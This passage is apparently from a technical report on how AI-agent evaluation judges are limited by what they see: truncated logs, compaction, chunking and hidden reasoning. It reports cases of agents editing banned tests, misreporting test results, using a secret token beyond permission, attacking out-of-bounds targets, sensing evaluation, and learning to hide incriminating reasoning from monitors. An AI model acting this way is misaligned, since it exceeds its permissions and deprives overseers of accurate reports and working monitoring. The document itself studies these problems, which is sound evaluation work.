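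Suppose an agent declines in message 3, starts work in message 7 and is still working at message 200. A judge that stops at the first refusal can't distinguish this from a persistent refusal, and a judge that reads only the last ten messages will find no refusal. A judge needs to see both parts of the run to call it a partial refusal. This distinction affects how to interpret a failing task score, because failure after 190 messages of real work, unlike a persistent refusal, is some evidence that the model could not solve the task.

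On 400 labelled samples, the judge had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting refusals. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The judge chose the right one of the four categories 99.0% of the time. Dubois and colleagues did not test shorter views, so we don't know how much less accurate the judge would have been with only a window of the transcript. The published code loads all messages but leaves Scout's second filter at its default, which removes the system message, so the judge did not see it. This matters little here because the judge's question is about the task the user set. But if a system message had forbidden part of that task, the judge would have counted a model's obedience to it as refusal.

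### Search hits

Before building that judge, Dubois and colleagues searched the assistant messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but they read the transcripts and found others that used different words, and the wording varied between generations of models. This is a particular problem when comparing models. If two models each refuse 20% of tasks, and the search catches 90% of one model's refusals and 45% of the other's, the measured rates will be 18% and 9%.

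Meridian Labs says that keyword searches produce more false positives than a language model but cost far less, and suggests running a search first and passing the hits to a model. The model can discard false positives, but it never receives the refusals that the search missed. If the search finds 60% of refusals and the model recognises 95% of those, together they find 57%, and a perfect model would raise this only to 60%.

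UK AISI notes that a scanner often returns a result only when it detects something. A run that a judge read and cleared may then look the same in the results as a run that no judge read. In Scout, a run may go unread because the scanner's author did not specify which messages or events to load, in which case Scout does not call the transcript scanner.

Searches work best on text that software produces in a fixed form, such as error messages, but the search pattern still has to match that form. Meridian Labs' search for missing commands requires a line number before the command's name, so it would not match the error "bash: nmap: command not found".

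A search can bring together messages from opposite ends of a run, which a window can't do. If the evaluator searched every role's messages in the invented run for "tests/", the hits would include the ban in the system message and, assuming the list of changed lines gives file paths, the edit. A judge with those two messages could answer the question. But if the user later allowed the edit without writing "tests/", the search would miss that message and the judge would wrongly flag the edit.

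### Chunks

An evaluator can also show a judge the whole transcript in pieces, either because it is too long for the judge's context window or by choice. The pieces may be single messages, pairs of a user message and its reply, or longer segments. Dubois and colleagues point out that the right size depends on the question. One tool call is enough to identify a timeout, but a judge looking for inconsistency across a conversation needs all of it. Pairs work well for refusals in a chat because the judge sees both the request and the reply.

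When an agent delegates work to other agents, Scout can divide the record by agent and have the judge read each part on its own. Suppose a user tells the main agent not to edit the tests, but the main agent asks a second agent to fix a bug without mentioning the ban, and the second agent edits a test. A judge could reasonably clear both parts, because neither shows both the ban and the edit, even though the system disobeyed the user. Scout doesn't combine the results across agents, so the evaluator would have to notice the connection.

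When Scout splits a long conversation into segments, it merges the results, and the evaluator can choose the rule. Suppose an agent refuses in the first of four segments and works normally in the other three. When asked whether the agent refused, the judge answers yes, no, no and no. The "any" rule gives yes, which is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether the agent ever refused. The "majority" rule gives no, which is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether it refused most of the time. The "last" rule also gives no, which is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether it was refusing at the end. None of these rules can show that the agent refused and then complied.

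A language model can merge the results instead. Meridian Labs describes how Scout gives this model the answer and explanation for each segment. The model could recognise a refusal followed by compliance from these. It would have more trouble with the invented run, because the first explanation would have to mention the ban and the last the edit. A judge that found nothing wrong with a segment has little reason to mention either.

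### When the reply is missing from the view

Sometimes a view leaves out messages by accident. LangChain's *LangSmith LLM evaluators scoring 0.0 when root run has no messages* (2026) describes a case from LangSmith, a service for recording and scoring what agents do. LangSmith stores each run as a tree, with one top-level record and records beneath it for individual steps. Its automatic judges read messages only from the top-level record. Some developers' code saved the agent's reply in a lower record, so the judge kept scoring correct answers 0.0, with the explanation that the agent had provided no output. A developer who opened the same run in LangSmith's interface could see the reply.

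A partial fix could turn the 0.0 into a 1.0. After the fix, the judge saw the reply but not the user's request, because the top-level record stored the request as plain text instead of in the list of messages that the judge reads. The judge wrote that the conversation contained no human requests, and apparently concluded that the agent had left nothing undone. Neither score is evidence about the agent, but the 1.0 is probably more harmful because people tend to investigate unexpected failures and accept successes.

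Other runs in the same project could receive sensible scores because their part of the code saved the reply in the right place. Differences in average scores would then partly reflect where the code saved its messages. For example, if only one type of request went through the faulty code, the agent would appear to be bad at that type of request.

LangChain advises developers to save both the request and the reply in the top-level record, in the expected format, and to use the prompt variable that collects messages from both. It also warns that one setting changes only the inputs displayed in the interface, so a developer could wrongly believe that the judge now sees the request. In both failures, the judge's written explanation described the problem correctly, so an evaluator who read a few explanations next to the scores would probably have caught it.

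### Judging from the request and the final reply

Even when the judge sees both the request and the reply, it may learn little about how the agent did the work. Mohammadi measured how much a judge can learn from them, using a simulated support desk where customers ask an online retailer for refunds. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check eligibility. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and its reply may assert only what the tool results support. The refund tool pays out even if the agent has not checked eligibility, so an agent can skip the check and still reach the correct result.

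A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, covering situations such as full refunds, restocking fees and orders the retailer had already refunded. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the altered sequence so that the tool results remained genuine. All 400 runs therefore had exact labels without human annotation. Four types of fault left the final reply identical to that of the correct run, and two changed it.

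Because each faulty run has a clean original, Mohammadi could calculate paired discrimination by counting pairs:

Δ = (a − b) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, a is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and b is the number in which it flags only the clean one. A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean ones scores +1, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0. For example, across 50 pairs in which the faulty reply contained an invented promise, one judge flagged only the faulty run in 10 pairs and only the clean run in 2, so it scored (10 − 2) / 50 = +0.16. Its recall on the same faults was 50%.

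The main comparison used the same model, Qwen2.5 14B, for both judges. The reply-only judge saw the request and the final reply, and was told that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a failure. The step judge saw every thought, tool call and tool result, and was told to check each step against the procedure. The table gives recall, with paired discrimination in brackets.

| Injected fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
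|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |
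| *Clean runs flagged* | | *33%* | *0%* |

The zeros for the first four types are expected because the reply-only judge saw the same thing for both runs in each pair. Someone who saw only the 76% might conclude that the judge was fairly good at spotting wrong refund amounts, even though it had no information about them.

The judge's recall differed between these four types because it tended to flag some kinds of reply even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 clean cases in which the retailer had already paid. It flagged none of the other 50 clean runs, all of which ended in escalation. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only where the agent should give a refund, so those faults were mostly in runs that the judge would have flagged anyway.

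Evaluators sometimes report recall separately for faults that lead to a wrong outcome and faults that do not. Splitting recall this way still overstated how well the reply-only judge detected faults. The judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome and 45% of the others, but its paired discrimination was only +0.39 and +0.05, respectively. Of its 105 flags on the first group, 55 were on runs whose reply was the same as the clean run's.

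Recall was also unstable. In October, Mohammadi reran the August prompt with the same model on a newer version of the software that serves it. The reply-only judge's recall on the four types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, and paired discrimination was still zero. An evaluator who tracked recall might have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these faults, although it had never been able to detect them.

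Recall can mislead even when the judge sees every step. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, achieved 99% recall by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including all the clean ones, and its paired discrimination was about zero. It also named the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged, so anyone who reviewed only its verdicts on faulty runs could easily have thought it was an excellent judge.

### The view and the instruction

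Mohammadi gave the two 14B judges different inputs and different tasks, so the first comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Mohammadi then published predictions for a second experiment, which tested all four combinations of input and task with one answer format. The table shows paired discrimination on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
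|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps, whatever instruction it was given. Asking it to check steps it couldn't see had no effect. The −0.01 difference comes from one pair in which the model gave different answers to identical text.

A judge that saw all the steps but was told to assess only the reply still reached +0.69. It flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. It also flagged 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product code, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice and never read the policy. The customer always got the correct result despite those last two faults, so a judge focused on the reply had less reason to object. Instructing the judge to check each step led it to catch the remaining faults. Neither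 judge that saw the steps flagged any clean run.

On the 100 faults that changed the reply, a judge with the step-checking instruction had a paired discrimination of +0.53 when it saw the steps and +0.49 when it didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. Most of the early stops are easy to spot from the reply alone, because the agent says only that it is looking into the matter and will get back to the customer.

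### Invented promises

The step judge did worst on the invented promises, although it saw everything it needed to catch them. Mohammadi added one of four sentences to an otherwise correct reply: that a replacement was on its way, that the agent had cancelled a subscription, that the customer had received a €10 voucher, or that a courier would collect the item. The tool results supported none of these claims, and the procedure in the judge's prompt allowed a reply to assert only what the tool results support.

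The step judge flagged the voucher all 8 times it appeared, but flagged the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run with the cancelled subscription, it went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and gave a clean verdict with 0.92 confidence. The judge mentioned the reply in its explanations for 39 of its 41 misses, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented content and accepted it. Mohammadi counted these cases by keyword, and a model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its verdict. Still, the judge had clearly processed some of the false promises without comparing them with the tool results.

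Asking the judge to concentrate on the reply raised paired discrimination on these faults only from +0.18 to +0.26, which could be chance. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the step judge tripled the cost and did not help, because in 32 of the 42 runs that the majority missed, the judge raised no flag in any of the three verdicts. A separate judge that lists each claim in the reply and looks for the tool result that supports it might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one. Some claims would also need a check against the end state, such as the retailer's database.

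### How far the results apply

Apart from the zeros on unchanged replies, the figures depend heavily on the set-up, which was one simulated support desk and two models that are small by current standards. A stronger judge might catch far more of the invented promises, and Mohammadi used only four sentences, so the result also depends on their wording. The injected faults are also artificial because in 75 runs the unchanged reply states the authorised amount although the agent refunded a different one. A judge that sees the steps can use this mismatch as an extra clue.

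Mohammadi also let the 14B model act as the agent in 60 runs, where the step judge had no clear advantage. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the 47 that the checker had passed. The step judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. In the 7 faulty runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if the problem had been solved. The injected early stops had an obvious holding message and were much easier to catch, and the step judge flagged 44 of those 50.

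The sample is only 60 runs, the same model was both agent and judge, and the checker can't detect invented promises or a repeated lookup in place of the policy. None of the agent's 60 replies matched the script's reply word for word, so faults in real runs may show in the reply more often than the injected ones did. How much a reply-only judge misses in practice therefore depends on which faults the agent tends to make.

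## Cutting long tool output and long transcripts

A judge may receive every message in a transcript but only part of some of them. When an agent runs a test suite, lists a directory or downloads a web page, a single command can return more text than a model can read at once. Software shortens this text, sometimes before the agent reads it and sometimes afterwards, so that only the judge sees the shortened version.

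### How software shortens text

The simplest method keeps the head, meaning everything up to a fixed length. In a format that Google Cloud documents for stored text, a 500-byte string with a 128-byte limit keeps its first 128 bytes, and a separate field gives the number of bytes removed. Keeping the head suits files and tables, whose opening lines explain the rest. But a program that crashes usually prints the reason last, so other software keeps the tail. The code in a tutorial from the cloud company Vercel, for example, keeps the last 5,000 characters of a command's output. Some software keeps both ends and removes the middle.

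A cap on each tool result doesn't cap the whole transcript. With a limit of 16 KiB per result, 300 tool calls can still produce 4.9 million bytes, or more than a million tokens. Some programs, including the judging program in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, therefore cap the whole transcript too. Whether a passage is kept then depends on how much text surrounds it. An edit in message 20 might be kept if the run ends at message 30, but be cut with the middle of the transcript if the agent continues to message 130.

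Dubois and colleagues suggest the same shortcut for human readers, who can cover more transcripts by reading some in full and only the start and end of others. They recommend this for getting to know the data, but say that such exploration is not rigorous evidence by itself.

A model can also summarise the text before the judge reads it. Unlike a fixed cut, a summary can keep a fact from any position in the text, but the summariser has to select the facts that matter. If it isn't given the judge's question, it may drop the detail needed to answer it.

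Compaction of the agent's own history often relies on such summaries. Inspect's automatic method first tries the model provider's compaction service and otherwise has a model write a summary. According to UK AISI, under the default prompt the summary should cover the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. That list doesn't include broken rules. The agent's own model writes the summary unless the evaluator names another, so an agent that misread a test result may well copy the mistake into its summary. A judge that reads only the summary would have no way to notice the mistake.

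Software can also save the full output to a file and give the agent a preview. LangChain's *TOO_LARGE_TOOL_MSG* gives the agent the file's path, the beginning and end of the result, and the number of lines missing between them. Pydantic's *tool output limits* calls this approach spilling, and gives the agent one tool to read parts of the saved output and another to search it. The missing output still exists, but the agent sees it only if it goes back to the file.

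### Default limits

Evaluators often use a default limit they didn't choose. UK AISI's *Options* gives a default maximum of 16,384 bytes for each tool result in Inspect. *Options* doesn't state which part of a longer result Inspect keeps, so an evaluator needs to look at a shortened result to find out. The latest Inspect release in UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) is version 0.3.287, dated October 31, 2026.

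Output can also be cut earlier, inside the sandbox. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, if a command prints more than 10 MB, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB and raise no error. A 12 MB log would lose its first 2 MB this way, and the tool-result limit would then remove nearly all of the rest.

Other agent software has similar limits. Docker's agent framework compacts the history at 90% of the context window, the same threshold as Inspect. *Silent Tool Truncation*, a personal blog post about coding agents, gives limits of 10 KiB or 256 lines for Codex and 25,000 tokens for Claude Code. A later blog post, *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026), describes Codex's 10 KiB limit as historical and shows a setting that lets users choose a limit in tokens.

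| Software | What it limits | Default | What happens above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | One tool result | 16,384 bytes | Shortens the result |
| Inspect | Output of one sandbox command | 10 MB | Keeps the end, with no error |
| Inspect | One file read from the sandbox | 100 MB | Raises an error |
| Inspect, with compaction on | The agent's history | 90% of the context window | Compacts the history |
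| Docker's agent framework | The agent's history | 90% of the context window | Compacts the history |
| Codex, historically | One tool result | 10 KiB or 256 lines | Keeps both ends |
| Claude Code | One tool result | 25,000 tokens | Shortens the result |

These rules also change between releases. Before its October 6, 2026 release, Inspect did not apply its tool-result limit to bridged tools, which it offers to agents that run as separate programs in the sandbox. That release also fixed a bug that could drop the task from the recorded conversation during recovery from an overfull context window. A judge reading a transcript from before the fix might see an agent working on a task that appeared nowhere in the transcript.

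### A failing test in the middle of a log

Suppose an agent changes how a program handles dates, then runs a script that executes six test suites in order. The script prints 60,000 characters, including a separate result for each suite, but its exit code reflects only the last suite. At character 31,000, in the third suite, an assertion fails because the result is March 1 instead of the expected February 29, and the log marks the failure "not ok". The other five suites pass. The agent reports that all tests pass, and the evaluator asks the judge whether the report is accurate.

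A program keeps the first and last 5,000 characters of the log for the judge. These contain the setup, some passing tests from the first suite, and the end of the sixth suite with the line "212 passed". If the program joins the two ends without marking the cut, the judge will probably accept the report and cite that line as evidence. A very attentive judge might notice that four suites are missing, but only if it knew that the script runs six.

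If the program inserts "50,000 characters removed" where it made the cut, the marker shows that the judge has only a sixth of the log. The judge still can't find the failure, so the best verdict it can give is "cannot tell". If the evaluator allows only pass or fail, the judge has to choose without enough evidence, and it may well choose pass because the text it can read shows no failure.

Dividing the same 10,000 characters differently between the head and tail wouldn't help, because the failure is too far from either end. Keeping only the head would require a limit of just over 31,000 characters to include it, and keeping only the tail would require 29,000. Keeping equal amounts of both would require 58,000, almost the entire log. Keeping both ends is a sensible default when nobody knows which end matters, but it requires the highest limit to reach something in the middle.

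### What the agent read and what the judge reads

The right verdict on the agent also depends on who received the shortened log. Suppose the tool removed the middle of the log before the agent read it, but the complete log is still on disk. A judge that reads the complete log sees a failed test and then the agent's claim that all tests pass. The judge may conclude that the agent hid or ignored the failure, but the agent never received that line, so its claim was false but not a lie.

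This assessment would change if the agent's copy marked the cut. An agent that read "50,000 characters removed" and still reported that all tests pass claimed more than it could know, when it could have rerun the third suite or opened the full log. The judge can fairly call that careless, but only if it has both the mark and the text the agent received.

Now suppose the agent received all 60,000 characters and only the judge's copy is shorter. If the agent correctly reports that a leap-day test in the third suite still fails, the judge won't find that test and may call the statement invented. If the agent instead reports that all tests pass, the judge can't see the failure that appeared in the agent's copy and may accept the report.

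In the case where the tool shortened the agent's copy, the questions an evaluator might ask need different copies and have different answers.

| Question | Copy the judge needs | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report true? | The complete log | No |
| Did the text the agent received support the report? | The agent's copy, with any mark | Not if it had a mark; without one, the agent had less reason for doubt |
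| Did the cut contribute to the false report? | Both copies | Probably, because the agent never received the failure |

A truncation mark is most useful if it identifies which program made the cut. "50,000 characters removed" could mean that the agent worked from incomplete output or that the evaluator shortened the transcript to save money, and the judge should treat the agent's report differently in the two cases.

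Evaluators can't always supply both copies. Inspect's log doesn't keep the text cut from a tool result, so the agent's copy may be the only one left. After compaction, the log has both the full history and, for each call to the model, a list of messages that UK AISI documents as the model's input. Until a fix on October 25, 2026, that list could change if the agent software later edited a message in place, so in older logs it may differ from what the model received.

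With compaction, the right copy also depends on which step the judge is assessing. Suppose the agent read the complete test log at step 40, and compaction cleared it before the final report at step 90. The judge needs the model's input at step 90 to assess the report, but the input at step 40 to assess whether the agent should have fixed the test.

A person who reads transcripts in a log viewer can make the opposite mistake and excuse an agent for overlooking something that was in its input. *Silent Tool Truncation* describes displays that shorten a result on screen even though the model received all of it.

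### Text that the judge received but did not use

A judge can also miss the failing assertion when it has the whole log. This leads to the same verdict as a cut but needs a different solution. An evaluator can tell which happened by searching the exact text the judge received for the deciding line. If the line isn't there, a better judge won't help, for the reason Mohammadi's zero scores on unchanged replies illustrate. If it is there, the evaluator can give the same judge a short excerpt containing it. A judge that flags the excerpt but not the full log has trouble with long input, while one that misses the line in both probably doesn't understand it.

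A judge may receive both shortened tool output and a shortened transcript. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 runs by web agents. Each judge received the goal, the address and action at every step, up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning per step, and up to 12,000 characters of a text outline of the final page. The judges that generate text had F1 scores of 84–90% for recognising needless repetition, but only 27–34% for unintended side effects. A plausible explanation is that repeated actions appear in the list of actions, while a side effect may appear only on an intermediate page that the judge never receives.

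But side effects are also hard to judge for other reasons. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a study of judges for long computer-use tasks, found that all its primary judges had lower recall for harmful side effects than for any other type of failure, even when the instructions mentioned side effects. A judge may confirm that the requested output exists and overlook the action that made the run unacceptable. The low scores in *To Jev or Not to Jev* therefore can't be attributed to the cuts alone, and they are based on only 19 runs with side effects.

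Language models often use the start and end of a long input better than the middle, a pattern researchers have known about since 2023 and call "lost in the middle". *General Decision Models* found it again in models from 2026. A judge given the full test log is therefore most likely to overlook the failure if it is in the middle, which is also the part that a cut keeping only the start and end would remove.

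*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges find errors in complete records of agents' work. It used 148 of these records, called traces. Some came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching for information, and others from SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix software bugs. Four annotators marked 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. In one trace, the agent printed a tool's whole output although its system message limited printing to 500 characters, so finding the error meant comparing that step with an instruction elsewhere. The judge had to give both the type and location of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on this combined measure.

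*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), a later study of the same traces, reports that 6–9% of the GAIA traces and 22–29% of the software traces had to be excluded because they were too long for judges that read a whole trace at once. Three of the models in the original study could not take in any of the software traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at locating errors fell from 0.546 on the GAIA traces to 0.238 on the software traces, and the newer GPT-5.4's fell from 0.292 to 0.070. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets also involve different kinds of work and different agents.

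GPT-4o, an older model, was worse at finding the exact step containing an error than a guess based on position. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), guessing the middle step of every TRAIL trace was correct for 10% of the GAIA traces and 3% of the software traces. GPT-4o, given each step's name, status and attributes, came within two steps of the error in 18% of traces but never named the exact step. This is a reason to compare any judge with a simple guess. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark where no fixed guess works. It also includes runs without errors, so a judge that always reports an error will sometimes be wrong.

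Long runs also contain more steps that a judge could mistake for the critical error. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked seven models to find the critical error in failed runs, and their average accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Annotators found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs. Only 50 of these, one per run, were critical, and the agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. A judge therefore has to work out which errors still mattered at the end, which is harder than noticing that an error occurred. *LONGRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on finding the step where a long run first went wrong, and the best method identified it in 13.2% of cases.

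Given these figures, an evaluator who relies on the judge's explanation to find out what went wrong should expect it to point to the wrong step fairly often. The figures don't mean that judges reach the wrong verdict on most long runs. Naming the exact step is much harder than deciding whether a run contains a fault, and a judge can correctly fail a run for an error that the annotators did not consider critical.

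### Larger limits

Raising the limit would preserve more of the output, but it adds much more processing for the agent than for the judge. At about four characters per token, the 60,000-character log is 15,000 tokens and the shortened version is 2,500. An agent that makes another 50 calls with the full log in its history processes 750,000 tokens of log text, compared with 125,000 for the shortened version. A judge that reads the run once processes only 12,500 more tokens with the full log than with the shortened one. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the log still takes up space in the agent's context window.

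*Agents Don't Paginate* argues for a generous limit on the agent's side too. Drawing on a study of how agents use tool results, it argues that including more of a result initially helps more than reranking its contents, because agents seldom ask for the rest. It also warns that a very high limit can crowd out other material the agent needs.

An evaluator can limit how much tool output the agent sees and still save the complete output for the judge. The judge then also needs the agent's shortened copy, clearly labelled, so that it doesn't blame the agent for overlooking text the agent never saw. The main drawback is that the judge has more to read.

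### Splitting with overlap

If the text is too long for one reading, a program can split it. According to Meridian Labs, Scout has done this automatically since March 16, 2026. The company's description of the segments doesn't mention overlap, which means repeating the end of each segment at the start of the next. Without overlap, a boundary can separate an error message from the command that caused it. With an overlap of 10,000 tokens, every passage up to that length appears whole in at least one segment. For a 300,000-token transcript split into 100,000-token segments, this overlap raises the number of segments from three to four and the total reading by 10%.

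Overlap doesn't help when the two facts are far apart, as with the ban and the edit in the invented run. Repeating the system message and the task at the start of every segment would solve that case with little extra text, but it would not help a judge connect two distant tool results, because nobody knows in advance which results to repeat.

Splitting has improved results, though with more elaborate methods than overlap. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* judges each span separately. Its method could evaluate every TRAIL trace, and its accuracy at locating errors held steady between the GAIA and software traces, while every other method's accuracy fell. *CodeTracer* (2026) organises a coding agent's run into a structured trace. Its F1 for locating faulty steps was higher than that of a simpler system, Mini-CodeTracer, by 1.2 percentage points on runs of up to 15 steps,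 3.8 points on runs of 16 to 40 steps and 5.1 points on longer runs. This kind of processing may therefore not be worth the effort on short runs.

Using more segments also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of clean segments, and the program flags a run if any segment is flagged, a clean run of ten segments has an 18% chance of a false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. An evaluator can reduce this chance by having the judge reread each flagged passage with more of the surrounding text, which takes another call.

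### Search tools for the judge

A judge with search tools can start from a short outline and open only the parts it needs. Zhang and colleagues use segment summaries this way, to find candidate steps, which their method then retrieves. This is safer than judging from the summaries alone because the judge reads the original text, although a misleading summary can lead it to the wrong segment. The judge can also miss an important step if the summary omits it and the judge never opens that segment.

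*AgentHorizon* found that tools improved some judges of long runs and left others unaffected, and it warns against assuming that more access to evidence means more accurate verdicts. A judge has to choose the right evidence and then understand what it implies for the user's request, and a search tool helps only with choosing the evidence.

In the test-log example, searching for "not ok" would find the failure cheaply, but searching for "fail" might find nothing. Pydantic's search tool matches exact text and limits the number of results, so even a well-chosen term can return an incomplete list. An empty search is therefore weak evidence that all tests passed. To support that conclusion, the judge would need to find the result of each of the six suites.

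## Removing or summarising the model's reasoning

When software cuts a tool result, somebody may still have the original, but evaluators often never had the model's original reasoning because the provider didn't send it to them. Judges rely on reasoning for questions about motive because it can show what the model was aware of when it acted, whereas tool output shows what happened on the machine.

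### The forms in which reasoning reaches a judge

A judge may receive the model's native reasoning in full. Developers have this text for their own models, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, and some providers have given it to customers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a study of how much a judge can learn from reasoning, compared OpenAI's models with three outside models whose full reasoning was available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek R1 model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

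Other providers return a reasoning summary, which a second model typically writes. In the invented run, the model notes in its native reasoning that replacing the date everywhere would also change the expected answer in a test. The summary might read "The model considered replacing the date throughout the project". This would be accurate but omit the one thought that shows the edit was deliberate. A judge can't tell from the summary whether the original reasoning contained anything more.

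A provider may also return the reasoning as an encrypted block. The agent software stores the block and sends it back with the next request so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Neither the evaluator nor the judge can read the reasoning.

Many agents write commentary between tool calls, such as "I'll run the tests next". This commentary is part of the visible output, though it is easily mistaken for reasoning because it is in the first person and describes plans. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that training rewards or penalises the output directly, but usually shapes the reasoning only through how much it helps the model reach a good answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training has taught the model not to display, such as an intention to misbehave. A judge that sees only the commentary is less likely to find such an admission.

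Finally, the judge may receive no reasoning at all. A blank can mean that the provider withheld the reasoning, that software dropped it, or that the model didn't generate any. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September 2026, produces empty or nearly empty reasoning more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless the log has a field for the status of the reasoning, the judge has to guess why it is blank.

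### Why the text is missing

Providers withhold reasoning partly to stop other developers from copying their models. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. A rival can train its own model on another model's output, a practice called distillation, and full reasoning is especially useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the answer. OpenAI has since strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for the models it released in November 2026, according to a company statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

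Withholding the raw reasoning from customers may also help to keep it informative. OpenAI describes reasoning as a private space in which training does not punish the model for what it thinks. If every customer could read the reasoning, some of it would embarrass the provider, which would then have a motive to train the model to reason more presentably. That training would make the reasoning less useful to a judge.

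Providers that hide or summarise reasoning sometimes make exceptions for evaluators, but access can change even within one evaluation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and OpenAI provided a version with visible reasoning for two of them. An evaluator in that position has to record which runs included reasoning, or nobody will be able to tell which of the judge's verdicts were based on it.

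Software can lose reasoning that the provider supplied. Most model services don't store the conversation, so the agent software resends the history with every request and may leave out reasoning from earlier turns to save space. Moving a conversation to a different model usually loses more. One provider can't decrypt another's reasoning blocks, so the software has to remove them, and it may also drop readable reasoning if the new model's message format has no place for it. An evaluator who replays a stored run, or converts it to a common format for judging, can end up with a transcript that has every tool call but none of the reasoning, and no sign that any was removed.

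If the software dropped the reasoning only from the model's input, the original log may still contain it. As with compacted tool output, the judge shouldn't assume that the model still had that reasoning at later steps.

Evaluators also remove reasoning on purpose. They may want judges to see the same kind of transcript for every model, or worry that a judge will accept the model's own account of what it did.

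### What the acts show without the reasoning

A judge that can't see the agent's reasoning can still see what the agent did. In a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI, the user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The tool calls show both actions, and the conversation shows that the user never explicitly permitted Astra to take the token. OpenAI says its evaluations suggest that highly destructive actions are generally incriminating enough for a judge that sees only the actions.

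If a model does poor work on a safety evaluation, its actions look much the same whether it held back deliberately, made an honest mistake or lacked the ability. Without the model's reasoning, a judge can report that the work was poor but has little basis for choosing between these explanations.

Reasoning can also show whether a model knew that it was breaking a rule. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. With a more explicit ban, it did so in 2 of 500. A judge could count these attacks from the tool calls alone. In a subset of runs especially likely to produce such attacks, the reasoning also showed that Astra had considered the limits of the task every time, so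 it hadn't just overlooked them.

Astra often asked the user for permission, and it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. A judge who saw only these actions might conclude that Astra had mistaken an automated reply for approval. In some of these runs, however, the raw reasoning showed that Astra had recognised the messages as automated, which a summary could easily leave out.

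The third kind of evidence is a suspicion of being tested, which can change what a verdict means even if the verdict stays the same. Astra often considered that UK AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacks outside targets only after correctly concluding that they are fake, the attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But UK AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting out of bounds, so a model writing "this is probably a simulation" doesn't make its behaviour harmless.

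Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would have seen the same low rate but had less reason to doubt that it reflected Astra's alignment.

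These suspicions can also be much more common in tests than in ordinary use. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes an OpenAI study, published in November, of six models. Depending on the model, the written reasoning included a suspicion of being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the analysed sessions from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures cover only what the models wrote, so they don't show that the suspicion changed any model's behaviour.

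### Experiments that compare views

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning helps a judge detect cheating. A weaker model checked a stronger model's coding runs, and it was much more effective when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But when the researchers trained the coding model hard to avoid incriminating thoughts, it learned to cheat without writing them down.

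OpenAI's December 2025 study covered far more situations, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three types:

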